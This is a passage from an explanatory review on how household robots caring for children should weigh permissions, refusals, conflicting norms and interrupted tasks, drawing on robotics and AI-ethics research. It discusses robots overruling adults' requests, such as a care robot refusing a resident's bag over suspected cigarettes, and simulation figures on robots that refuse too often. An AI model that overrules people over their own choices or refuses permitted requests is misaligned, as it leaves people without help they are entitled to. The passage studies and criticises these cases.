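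Another team designed its policy as a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks that the robot works through before it acts. The design tags objects such as knives and medicines as dangerous, to mark which requests need further checks. The robot then estimates how pleasant the requester's mood is and how agitated they are, and takes more care over giving a dangerous object to someone in a highly emotional state. The person's age or allergies can override the result. This partly meets the judges' objection, since the robot will treat the same knife differently depending on who wants it and how they seem. But with children, mood is a poor guide to danger, and age is a better one. A four-year-old can calmly ask for a bottle of tablets, and a ten-year-old having an asthma attack will be frightened when asking for an inhaler.

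*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), an entry to the 2023 contest, describes a robot that considers why a person is asking for something. Its "intelligent disobedience" is modelled on guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands. The robot has constant objectives, such as keeping people safe. It works out what the person wants now and how they expect to get it, checks that plan against the constant objectives, and tries to resolve any conflict. In the paper's example, Mohammed, a care-home resident with breathing problems and depression, asks the robot to help him relax by fetching a bag. The robot offers chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants the cigarettes that may be inside, declines, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

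Paster and colleagues point out that the bag might hold only a phone. They also assume that Mohammed shares the robot's goal of protecting his health, when he may prefer to smoke. It is hard to justify overruling a grown man about his own cigarettes, though the case for overruling a four-year-old is much stronger. Working out her purpose would also help with the ball, since a child who wants a game will often accept a different one. They also acknowledge that their framework offers no guidance when several users have conflicting objectives, which is a bigger gap for family use.

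### When refusing does harm

A guide dog should stay put if its blind owner says "go" as a car runs a red light. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a robot should likewise be able to refuse an instruction, but must give its reasons, and that people should be able to override some refusals. They would let users override a refusal when the danger is only to themselves, because a surgeon, for instance, may judge a risk worth taking, but not when it threatens other people nearby who have not agreed to it. A user could also override a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds after understanding the violation and accepting liability for it.

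These rules suit adults. A four-year-old who asks the robot to lift her onto the worktop mainly endangers herself, but she cannot judge the risk or accept liability, so she should not be able to override anything.

These rules can be too strict for parents. Suppose a father tells the robot to open the stair gate so that his toddler can practise climbing. He could not override a refusal, because the danger is to someone other than himself. Parents take small risks on their children's behalf every day, and a manufacturer that blocked them would impose its own level of caution on every family that bought the robot. A sensible compromise would depend on how serious the harm could be. A parent could accept the risk of a bruise, but the robot would still refuse to leave a baby alone in the bath.

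Whether a person can override the robot should also depend on what they know. Slavkovik and colleagues' general rule would let a blind owner override a guide dog, because the danger is to the owner, yet they count this among the cases where the human should have no choice. The exception is consistent with the rule if it applies because the owner does not know about the car. By the same reasoning, a parent should be told about the smoke before overriding the robot by phone.

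A refusal can also hurt someone. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, imagine a robot caring for a largely immobile person who wakes in severe pain and asks for painkillers. The robot must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine, but the connection is down. It knows that the painkillers would be harmless, so it must either break its rule or leave the patient in needless pain. The table of permissions for the example household has the same flaw. If the ten-year-old has an asthma attack while the grandparent is out of earshot, the rule "no medicine for children" prevents the robot from giving the child the inhaler.

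Let p be the probability that obeying would cause harm, H the severity of that harm, and C how bad it would be to refuse a safe instruction. Refusing is better when pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(H + C). With invented numbers, opening the garden door for the four-year-old might have H = 99 and C = 1, so the robot should refuse if the chance of harm is above 1%. For the inhaler, H might be 10 and C 90, so the robot should refuse only if the chance is above 90%. A robot that used the same cut-off for every request would therefore handle at least one of these badly.

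Scheutz and Malle propose that the robot first look for a permitted alternative. If there is none, a moral-reasoning component decides whether breaking the rule is the lesser wrong. If it is not, the robot stops. They describe this as a first step, and most of the difficulty is in the moral reasoning. The next section covers formal ways of deciding between rules.

Simulations suggest that robots trained to avoid harm will also refuse too often. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) gives a simulated robot a mixture of safe and risky commands. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70% of the risky commands, and one that refused above a fixed level of estimated risk caused harm on 26%. A robot trained by trial and error caused harm on 0.5%, but it refused about 19 times per episode, compared with 11 for the fixed-rule robot. Only 78% of its refusals were justified, compared with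 91% of the fixed-rule robot's.

Four versions of the trained robot then faced unfamiliar types of user and, in some runs, noisier estimates of risk. Refusals rose from 14–17 per episode to 25–31, but the extra caution did not make up for poor information, and harm rose from under 2% of risky commands to 8–11%. The users were simulated with equations, so the percentages are a poor guide to harm in a real kitchen, though a robot in a new home will also often be unsure what is risky.

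### Asking, waiting, offering something else and fetching an adult

The robot can often ask for clarification or propose an alternative instead of obeying or refusing outright. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, removing these two options raised harm from 1.7% to 5% of risky commands. It also cut the F1 score, which combines how many necessary refusals the robot made with how many of its refusals were necessary, from 0.81 to 0.46. No other change worsened the results as much. The simulation's design partly guarantees this result, however, because each request for clarification automatically halves the noise in the robot's estimate of risk. Asking a four-year-old is less reliable, because she can say whether she wants to play catch but probably not whether anyone is walking under the window.

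Waiting is a good choice when nothing gets worse in the meantime. The robot can leave the ball until the grandparent comes back into the room, but delaying the inhaler could be dangerous.

A safer alternative works best when it gives the child most of what she wanted, such as rolling the ball along the hallway. The robot may also have to remove the original danger. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated household tests, includes a young child, Lily, who asks for a cup of wine that she thinks is juice. Saying no leaves the cup within her reach, so the robot has to move it to pass.

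When the robot calls an adult, it should start with the nearest one who has authority over the matter, since they can get there fastest, and then try the parent's phone. Somebody has to decide in advance what the robot does if nobody answers. For example, the parent could tell the robot to hand over the inhaler and keep calling. The robot could keep the garden door locked unless there is a fire.

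Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that how a robot phrases a refusal also matters. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to rate robots' responses to dangerous requests. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 for a robot that obeyed, 6.11 for one that refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 for one that refused and offered an alternative. Every request was clearly risky, so participants never rated a robot that refused something harmless, and no scenario was set in a family home.

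A full explanation of a refusal can backfire with a child. If the robot says "I can't bring you the tablets from the top shelf", she learns where the tablets are. If it explains that it will open the door for anyone who promises to be careful, she will make that promise. A short reason that names the parent may work better, such as "Your mum wants you to stay inside". One parent in the study by Xu and colleagues liked the robot reinforcing her message about family cooperation, which slightly supports this idea.

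### Recognising who is speaking

These permissions work only if the robot can tell people apart. Robots in the RO-MAN competition didn't have to, because the organisers supplied the requester's identity with each request, along with the location of every person and object. Identifying people is harder in real homes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the robot once mistook a daughter for her mother, and five families reported that it had trouble sensing the situation or who was present.

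Every way of identifying a speaker has weaknesses. Voice recognition works from the next room, but it may mistake a ten-year-old or a recording for the child's mother. Face recognition needs the speaker in view. An app identifies only the account, so a child who knows the passcode to a parent's phone can give instructions as the parent. The robot can combine these methods and ask for more proof as the possible harm increases. It needs no proof to start a game. A matching face and voice might be enough for a request for scissors, while unlocking the garden door could also require a code.

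The robot should require strong evidence before it gives anyone an adult's authority. If it mistakes the four-year-old for her parent, she can get the garden door open, whereas a parent mistaken for a child only has to repeat the request and enter a code. The robot should also treat "Mummy said I can" as the child's own request until her mother confirms it.

If the robot cannot tell who is speaking, the safest default is to give them only the four-year-old's permissions. The speaker can stop the robot or start a game, and if they ask for anything else, the robot explains how to confirm who they are. This would be tiresome for a new babysitter, so the parent should register the babysitter before going out. The speaker's identity matters less when the robot can check a claim itself. If an unknown voice shouts that the kitchen is on fire, the robot can look for smoke, and if it finds any, it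 should open the garden door no matter who shouted.

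## How can a robot work out which instruction or rule wins?

Even when a robot knows who is speaking and what they may ask for, two valid instructions can clash. In the example household, the parent has told the robot to keep the four-year-old indoors. Suppose the manufacturer has also given it a rule to get people away from a fire. If the kitchen is burning, the robot cannot follow both. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a case where the robot ought to bring about φ and ought to bring about ψ, but φ and ψ are not possible together.

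A robot given two conflicting norms needs a way to set one aside. In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, so from "keep her in" and "take her out" the robot could derive an unrelated duty, such as emptying the fridge. Logicians call this normative explosion. To avoid it, the robot could give each norm a numerical weight, follow rules with built-in exceptions, look up how the family decided similar cases, or ask a language model.

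### Giving each norm a weight

Kasenberg and Scheutz write a norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩. The weight w is a positive number for how much the norm matters, and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ is true at every step from now on, F φ means that it is true at some step, X φ means that it is true at the next step, and φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ is true. "Keep her indoors" becomes G indoors, and "keep her indoors until I am back" becomes indoors U parentHome.

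The robot also needs a model of the home called a Markov decision process. It lists the states the home can be in, the actions open to the robot in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated two rooms, a person who wanders between them making messes, and a robot vacuum cleaner with four norms.

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
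| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬speaking) | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them get injured | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

At every step, the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm costs the robot that norm's weight. The total violation cost is

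Viol = Σ γᵗWₜ, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where Wₜ is the combined weight of the norms it suspends at step t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later violations count for a little less and the sum stays finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz set it at 0.99.

To find the behaviour with the lowest expected cost, the software turns each formula into a small state machine that tracks whether the robot is keeping to the norm. Suspending the norm freezes its machine for a step. The software combines these machines with the model of the home. It then calculates the expected cost of each combined state from the costs of the states that can follow it, and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The result is a policy, which gives the robot an action for each state.

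In one scenario, the vacuum cleaner finds a puddle that would damage it. Vacuuming the puddle carries a penalty of 200. Waiting three steps for it to evaporate carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room if the person makes a mess there. In the next scenario, the robot finds broken glass and cannot warn anyone. The person has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass instead, which damages it and carries a penalty of 200.

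In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrives. Interrupting the call has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

That last result is a bad sign for a home with children. In the simulation, a person who has heard the warning can walk into the room safely, but a four-year-old may forget it or want to see the glass. The result also depends on γ. If γ were 0.999, leaving the glass forever would carry a total penalty of 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up. An engineer who chose γ to keep a sum finite would therefore unintentionally determine whether the robot removes the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that it is debatable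 whether future violations should count for less. One alternative they consider, the average penalty per step over an unlimited time, would ignore temporary violations.

In the example household, suppose the parent's instruction has a weight of 50 and an injury has a weight of 40,000, as in the simulation. Suppose too that the garden is safe and each step lasts a minute. Each minute the child is kept outside then adds a penalty of 50, and each minute she is kept inside adds an expected penalty of 40,000p, where p is the chance that she gets hurt indoors in that minute. The robot should open the door when p is above 1 in 800. A spreading fire would easily exceed that threshold, but burnt toast would not. Once the fire is out, keeping her in the garden still adds 50 a minute but no longer makes her safer, so the robot has a reason to bring her back in. The main attraction of weights is that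 the robot overrides the parent's instruction only for as long as it must, without anyone having to write an exception for fires.

But the same arithmetic can go wrong. A parent annoyed that the robot once let the child out might raise the weight to 500. That moves the threshold to 1 in 80, so the danger would have to be ten times greater than before for the robot to let her out. Few parents would realise that this also changes what the robot does in a fire.

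A robot could rank preventing injury strictly above its other norms, so that no number of lesser norms could outweigh it. Kasenberg and Scheutz discuss strict rankings of this kind and leave them for future work. A strict ranking protects the child from a badly chosen weight, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of injury would then outrank everything else, and the robot would never let her go into the garden.

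The method guarantees a policy with the lowest possible expected violation cost only if the model of the home and the weights are right. Even then there is a technical exception, though it did not arise in Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests. They assume that the robot knows every probability in the model, and admit that this rarely happens in practice. No family can say how likely a four-year-old is to get hurt in a smoky hallway. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of keeping and suspending them for each physical action, and with 20 there are more than a million. They suggest that software could consider only the norms that seem relevant, but any norm it left out would in effect have a weight of zero.

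### Writing exceptions into the rules

A family could instead write defeasible rules, which hold unless a stated exception applies. The SLEEC method produces such rules for robots. SLEEC stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms the rules are meant to respect.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a method for writing a robot's rules and shows how to turn them into logic. A group that may include philosophers, lawyers and specialists in the robot's field starts from broad principles, such as respect for a person's choices. They list what the robot can do and draft a simple rule that connects the principles to those abilities. Then they look for conflicts, refine the rule and check it again.

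The standard example is a care robot in a nursing home. Under the draft rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's choice, but it could expose someone who is getting dressed. The group therefore adds an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains shut and explains why. The refusal might cause distress, so they add an exception to that exception. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains.

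Translating this into logic takes some care, because "unless" means less than people tend to assume. If a parent says, "Keep her indoors unless an adult is outside", the robot must keep her in when no adult is outside, but the sentence leaves open whether she may go out when one is. Troquard and colleagues therefore define "φ unless ψ" as only ¬ψ → φ (if ψ is false, then φ). To cover the case where ψ is true as well, the rule needs the form "φ unless ψ, in which case χ", which means (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ).

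A whole rule is a chain of these. If C₀ is the trigger, C₁ and C₂ are exceptions, and O₀, O₁ and O₂ are the matching duties, the chain becomes

(C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂).

For the curtains, let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. The duties are o (open the curtains), n (do not open them) and s (say why). The rule is then

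(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

Standard software can combine this formula with what the robot has sensed to derive what the robot ought to do. If the user asks, is undressed and is calm, the software derives only n and s.

The chain has a trap for anyone who writes rules by adding exceptions as they think of them. A parent might produce this:

- When the four-year-old asks to go into the garden, keep the door shut,
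- unless an adult is outside, in which case open it,
- unless the gate is open, in which case keep the door shut and tell the adult,
- unless the house is on fire, in which case open it.

Each exception in this rule applies only when all the earlier ones do, so the fire exception works only if an adult is outside and the gate is open. If the house is on fire and no adult is outside, the first line applies and the robot keeps the door shut. One repair is to open the door if there is a fire or an adult is outside, unless the gate is open and there is no fire. Combined conditions like these are allowed, and Troquard and colleagues show that they do not put the reasoning into a harder class of problem. The repaired rule still applies only when the child asks, so the family also needs a separate rule that a fire triggers by itself.

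Missing information can lead the robot to the wrong decision too. Troquard and colleagues also write the curtain rule in two programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming, in which a program treats anything it has no record of as false. If the robot hasn't recorded that the user is dressed, the program treats the user as undressed. This mistake is cautious, because the curtains stay shut as long as the user is calm. The same assumption is dangerous in the garden rule. If the robot hasn't looked at the gate, the program has no record that it is open, so it treats the gate as shut and the robot lets the child out. A safer rule would require the robot to confirm first that the gate is shut.

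Whether an exception is suitable also depends on who the user is. The curtain rule gives way when the user is very distressed, which may be kind to an adult in a nursing home. If the garden rule had the same exception, a four-year-old would soon learn to scream to get the door opened.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a person who refuses medicine from a care robot, where respecting the person's choice conflicts with preventing harm. The paper maps the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram from the study of human work. One side goes up from an alert to an assessment of the situation, the comparison of goals is at the top, and the other side goes down to tasks and actions. The robot handles the alert and the routine steps. People decide in advance which goal should win, and the robot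 carries out that choice.

One example gives a robot four rules for when someone refuses medicine. If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as an inhaler, the robot gives it and calls for support at once. If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot has two hours. If it isn't critical, such as a vitamin, the robot accepts the refusal and counts it. After ten refusals, it calls for support.

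The first rule is debatable because it requires the robot to give medicine to someone who has refused it. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that this choice is morally correct. They had not yet consulted doctors, carers or patients, which they name as the next step.

Their formal version seems to contain a slip. The written two-hour rule covers medicines of moderate or low urgency, but the exception in the code applies only when urgency is below medium. A medicine of medium urgency therefore falls under the first rule, and the robot would have to give it within one minute. The written rule also makes the robot wait two hours before acting, while the code lets it act at any point within two hours. These errors are small, but specialists wrote and checked this published example, which has only four rules. A family with 40 rules would probably make more. A later section covers ways to prove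 that a robot's software matches its rules.

Townsend and colleagues also raise a difficulty for weights. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that we usually can't work out whether an act is right by adding up the separate contributions of each consideration. An adult in the garden is normally a good reason to let the child out, but hardly a reason at all if the adult is asleep, so no fixed weight is right for the adult's presence. An exception can express this directly ("unless the adult is asleep"). With weights, somebody would have to include whether the adult is asleep in the model of the home and estimate how much more often children get hurt when the adult nearby is asleep.

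The drawback is that somebody has to think of each exception. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a group can't be sure it has found them all.

### Following past decisions

Parents rarely write rules. They decide case by case, and children use an answer such as "yes, because Grandpa is out there" to work out what will probably happen next time. Judges in common-law countries work similarly, since earlier decisions limit what a later court may decide.

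Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed a way for robots to acquire norms in 2022. Canavotto's talk on the approach, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), describes building up a body of norms piece by piece, from many people's decisions and in response to particular circumstances. Canavotto offers a robot childminder as one possible application.

The reason model shows how such a robot could reason. It is a formal account of precedent that Horty helped to develop in research on AI and law. The model describes a situation by its factors, the facts that favour one outcome or the other. A decided case has three parts: the factors that were present, the outcome, and the reason, which is the factor or set of factors that the decision-maker relied on. The decision ranks the reason above each factor on the losing side of that case, and above any combination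 of them.

Suppose that on Monday the four-year-old asks to go into the garden. The parent has told the robot to keep her indoors, but the grandparent is outside. The robot phones the parent, who says, "Let her out, because there's an adult there". The factors are:

- a: an adult is outside (counts for letting her out)
- i: the parent has given a standing instruction to keep her indoors (counts for keeping her in)

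The outcome is "out" and the reason is {a}, so the decision sets the priority {i} < {a}. An adult's presence outranks the instruction.

On Tuesday she asks again, and the robot finds the same two factors. To keep her in, it would have to rely on {i}, which would set the priority {a} < {i}. That contradicts Monday's decision, which binds the robot to open the door. It would also be bound if there were a further reason to let her out, such as sunshine.

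On Wednesday the garden gate is open. This adds a factor for keeping her in:

- g: the garden gate is open

If the robot keeps her in because of the gate, the new priority is {a} < {g}. Monday's decision compared the adult with the instruction and did not involve a gate, so the two priorities are consistent and the robot is not bound to let her out. In general, an earlier case binds the robot when every factor in the reason for that decision is present again and the losing side has no new factor.

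The robot is not bound to keep her in on Wednesday either, because letting her out would be just as consistent with Monday's case. The model leaves the question open, so the robot needs a default, such as keeping the door shut while it asks the parent. If the parent replies, "Keep her in, the gate's open", this becomes a new case. It will bind the robot the next time an adult is outside and the gate is open, even without a standing instruction that day.

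How the parent words the reason therefore matters. If the parent had said, "Keep her in, because the gate's open and I told you to", the reason would be {i, g}, and the case would not bind the robot on a day without the instruction. Parents on the phone at work will not choose their words as carefully as judges do, so the robot should ask which facts mattered.

This method guarantees that the robot will never make a decision that contradicts the ones it has stored. But if the first ruling was careless, the robot has to repeat the mistake every time the same factors are present. Parents need a way to overrule old decisions, and some decisions should expire as the child grows. Strict consistency would also favour whoever ruled first. If the grandparent decided on Monday that an adult's presence outranks the instruction, the parent could not rule the opposite on Tuesday without contradicting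 the stored decision. A family could give the parent's rulings priority over the grandparent's, just as higher courts can overrule lower ones.

A missing factor is more dangerous. If nobody has told the robot that gates matter, it can't tell Wednesday from Monday and must let the child out. The same happens if its camera misses the open gate. Factors are also crude. "An adult is outside" is true whether a grandparent is watching her or asleep in a deckchair. With precedent, a family has to write fewer rules in advance, but somebody still has to decide which facts the robot looks for.

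### Asking a language model

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about children, gates and scissors, so its output may include a consideration that nobody in the family has listed. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) propose using a language model as a robot's source of norms. (MASs are multi-agent systems, in which several people or programs interact.) In their example, a child under three asks a childcare robot called Rosie for a large pair of scissors so that they can cut up paper and colour the pieces.

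Rosie knows some general norms but not every case they cover. It consults a language model trained on childcare scenarios and goes through four steps:

- It asks whether fetching the scissors would violate any norms, and learns that two would be violated.
- It asks for an explanation of those norms.
- It asks for another action that gives the child what he wants without violating them. The model suggests asking his mother whether he may use safety scissors.
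- It replies to the child, and then plans the actions it has promised: get the mother's consent and bring the safety scissors.

Rosie then stores the specific norms it has learned so it can act faster in similar cases. Savarimuthu and colleagues compare this to how people follow familiar norms quickly and think harder about new ones.

The suggested answer is good because it offers the child something close to what he asked for and leaves the decision to someone with authority over it. The other three methods would have suggested safety scissors only if a programmer had already listed them as an option.

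Storing the norms is risky because, if the model's answer was wrong, the robot will repeat the mistake without checking. Even a correct answer can go out of date or be applied too broadly. For example, "He may have the safety scissors if his mother agrees" could become "he may have the safety scissors", and the robot might hand them over on a day when his mother would have refused. A family should be able to read and delete the stored norms.

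Savarimuthu and colleagues describe a vision for research and did not build or test Rosie. They list several obstacles. Language models produce false statements, reason less reliably than people and need carefully written prompts to give good answers. Somebody must convert the robot's observations into text and the model's text back into actions. Training data for a particular culture is hard to get, and some researchers object to using AI for moral judgements at all. Savarimuthu and colleagues expected researchers to overcome most of the models' own limitations in the near future, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

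Researchers have built and tested parts of such a system, though not in a robot that looks after children. Savarimuthu and colleagues describe Delphi, a model that takes a one-sentence description of a situation and returns a judgement such as "ok", "rude" or "wrong". Delphi judges each sentence without further context, so "giving a child scissors" would get the same answer whether the child was two or ten. Its successor, ClarifyDelphi, learned to ask questions about the missing context. Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi to restrict what a software agent could do in interactive stories. These systems work with text that people have already written. A home robot would have to write the description itself, and because the model can only judge what the description includes, the robot would first have to notice that the child is two and that the scissors are sharp.

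The method gives no guarantee comparable to those of the other methods. The same request may get a different answer if it is worded differently, and a child can influence the wording. If the four-year-old tells the robot that the scissors are for Mummy, that claim becomes part of the model's input.

### Unforeseen cases, explanations and disagreements

The table compares how the four methods would handle the open gate if nobody had planned for it, what a parent could learn afterwards, and where a family would have to settle its disagreements.

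| Method | Unplanned open gate | Explanation available to a parent | What the family has to agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Counts only if the model of the home links open gates to injury | Which norm the robot suspended, and the costs | A number for every norm |
| Rules with exceptions | Robot follows the existing rule and lets her out | The line of the rule that applied | The wording and order of exceptions |
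| Precedent | Robot treats it as an old case and lets her out, unless gates are a listed factor | The earlier decision and its reason | Whose decisions count |
| Language model | May spot the danger if the description mentions the gate | A fluent reason, which may not be the real cause of the answer | Which model and instructions to use |

The most worrying failures in the second column are those in which the robot opens the door with no sign that anything is unusual. When a rule or precedent covers a case on paper, the robot can't tell from it whether the case contains something new. A language model could look for anything that the rules and past cases leave out. If it found something, the robot would ask an adult before going on, so the model wouldn't make the final decision. A false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary question. If the model missed the gate, the family would be no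 worse off than without the model, provided they didn't rely on it to catch everything.

Precedent seems to give families the most useful explanations, because a parent can check and dispute a reason like "You let her out on Monday because Grandpa was there". Most parents would have little to argue with if the robot said "The violation cost was 50 rather than 2,000", even if that was accurate. Kasenberg and Scheutz keep their norms in explicit logic partly so that a robot can justify itself. A robot could also translate the numbers into words, such as "I took her outside because I thought the smoke was more dangerous", but parents still wouldn't see how it arrived at the weights.

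Disagreements are hardest to handle when people express their priorities as numerical weights. If the parent wants a weight of 5,000 on staying indoors and the grandparent wants 50, an average of 2,525 represents neither view, and they may not know what it would make the robot do. They can argue more easily about a particular case, such as whether the child may go out when an adult is there but the gate is open.

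Townsend and colleagues suggest that people who write a robot's rules use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing principles without knowing which position they will occupy. They cite experiments in which this led people to reason more about fairness. In the example household, the parent and grandparent would each imagine that they might be the four-year-old, who wants to play outside but would be the one hurt if something went wrong. This may make them more careful, but it will not tell them how much risk to accept for an afternoon in the garden. Someone must still decide, and the permissions in the previous section give the parent the final say.

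Manufacturers will have to make some of these choices before a robot reaches any home. They could sensibly write a few rules about dangers such as fire and deep water that no family ruling can cancel, and leave the rest to the family's own decisions. A language model would point out what both had missed. WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, a page from a Viennese research funder, describes a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that already tries to combine language models, logic and legal reasoning. According to the page, writing every norm by hand can be impractical, while norms that a machine has learned from data are uncertain and make its decisions harder to justify.

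## What should the robot do when its instructions change in the middle of a task?

Software can cancel a task in a fraction of a second, but cancelling it doesn't undo what the robot has already done. Suppose the robot in the example household is carrying a pan of boiling water when the parent phones and tells it to go to the front door. The methods in the previous section can determine which instruction takes priority, but if it is the new one, the robot will still be holding a hot pan near the four-year-old.

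### Duties that outlast a task

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a safety duty should last until the surroundings are safe, whether or not the robot finishes the task that created it. They use "open-world safety" to mean that a household robot keeps to its safety requirements in situations its developers did not foresee, including when it cannot do what someone has asked. Their position paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, relies on thought experiments about an imaginary robot called Tony and reports no new experiments, so the physical evidence below comes from other groups.

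The paper names two properties that a robot must maintain. Protection validity means that the robot's constraints still fit the situation and what has happened so far. "Keep the pan level" fits a full pan but serves no purpose once the pan is empty. Protection viability means that the robot still has a safe way to meet those constraints. A robot carrying boiling water down a narrow hallway may have the right rule but no safe way to follow it if a child runs round the corner.

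An unfinished task can therefore be a good result, which Tsai and colleagues call safe non-completion. For example, a robot that puts the pan down and never drains the pasta leaves the meal unfinished but protects the child. Tsai and colleagues want tests to count safe non-completion separately from failures that hurt someone and from needless refusals.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the robot's other software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to do something safe. Near a four-year-old, the robot will probably be short of time before it is short of information or control.

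### How the protection fails

Tsai and colleagues describe three ways a robot can lose its protection: it misreads the situation, loses track of what happened earlier, or reacts too late to respond safely.

In their example of misreading, a desk lamp's cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can plan an arm path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher off the table.

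Safe movement also depends on what the robot is holding. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the names of the object in a robot arm's grip and the objects around it. A filter used the model's answers to limit the arm's movement. For example, the arm could carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. The filter also checks commands from a human operator, so it might catch a mistake by a parent controlling the robot remotely. A robot that swaps a pan for a parcel would need new limits.

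In a test with a four-legged Spot robot, most of the failures happened because the software misread the scene. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to identify, from the robot's camera images, where it should not walk, such as around a wet-floor sign. The robot did the right thing in 26 of 30 runs. One failure came from an overly cautious rule, and in the others the software misidentified something or put a boundary in the wrong place. The robot never crossed a boundary that the software had drawn correctly. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the unsafe movements.

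Tsai and colleagues illustrate lost history with a case in which Tony wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing it, and is later asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. The task log may list the cloth as cleaned, but starting to rinse a cloth, finishing the rinse and getting the paint out are different events. The robot should lift the restriction on using the cloth only when it has evidence about that same cloth, such as a new observation, a valid confirmation or a prediction from a trusted physical model. Until then, it should keep the restriction and check again or ask.

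The same test works for a hot pan, which looks the same as a cold one through an ordinary camera. A heat sensor could show that the pan has cooled, or the grandparent could confirm it. The robot could also estimate this from the time that has passed, provided nobody has put the pan back on the hob.

*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that remembers objects after they leave the camera's view. In its example, a robot waters a plant beside a power strip that it saw earlier but can no longer see. In simulated household tasks, the system finished 59% safely with the memory and 21% without it. An ordinary planner also finished 59% of the tasks, but none of them safely. These figures are rough, because every score for fire hazards is 0, 50 or 100%, which suggests that very few tasks involved them.

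Li and colleagues' design lets the planner ignore a warning with a set probability, so that the risk checker can't block the planner forever. This would be a poor choice around children. A robot holding boiling water should put it down and ask an adult instead of leaving the decision to chance.

The third failure, reacting too late, is partly due to slow computing. The vision-language model that Ravichandran and colleagues used took 4.1 seconds per image on average. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about two metres and a child walking at 1 m/s covers about four. A slow model can classify the pan as dangerous and set a slow walking speed, but a faster controller has to react when the child stands up. Tsai and colleagues recommend this division and point out that the fast controller must receive enough context to respond correctly. Here, that context includes the fact that the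 pan is full and hot.

### The hot pan, step by step

In this invented example, the robot has just lifted the pan off the hob to drain it at the sink. The four-year-old is playing on the kitchen floor two metres away, and the grandparent is in the living room. A courier rings the doorbell. The parent, who is at work, sees the alert and phones the robot to say, "Go to the front door."

| Time | What the robot does | What remains to be dealt with |
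|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Slows down and keeps hold of the pan | Hot pan, hob still on, child nearby |
| 1 s | Tells the parent, "I'm holding a hot pan. I'll put it down, then go" | The same |
| 3 s | Sees the child walking over, brakes gently, turns the pan away from her, tells her to stay back and calls the grandparent | The same, with less time |
| 10 s | Sets the pan on the back of the hob, turns the handle inwards and checks that it is steady before letting go | Hot pan, hob still on, child nearby |
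| 14 s | Turns off the hob and checks that it is off | Hot pan, child nearby |
| 30 s | Tells the grandparent that the pan is hot and waits for them to agree to stay with her | Hot pan, now with an adult present |
| 40 s | Checks where the child is, then opens the front door | Keeping her indoors |
| 3 min | Shuts the front door, comes back and looks at the kitchen again before offering to drain the pasta | Hot pan |

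The robot's duties fall into three groups:

- Finish before leaving: put down the pan and turn off the hob.
- Hand over: supervision of the child near the pan. Calling the grandparent is not enough, because they may not have heard. The handover happens when they accept it.
- Keep: the record that the pan is hot, and the parent's standing instruction to keep the child indoors. That instruction applies to the front door too, which the robot is about to open.

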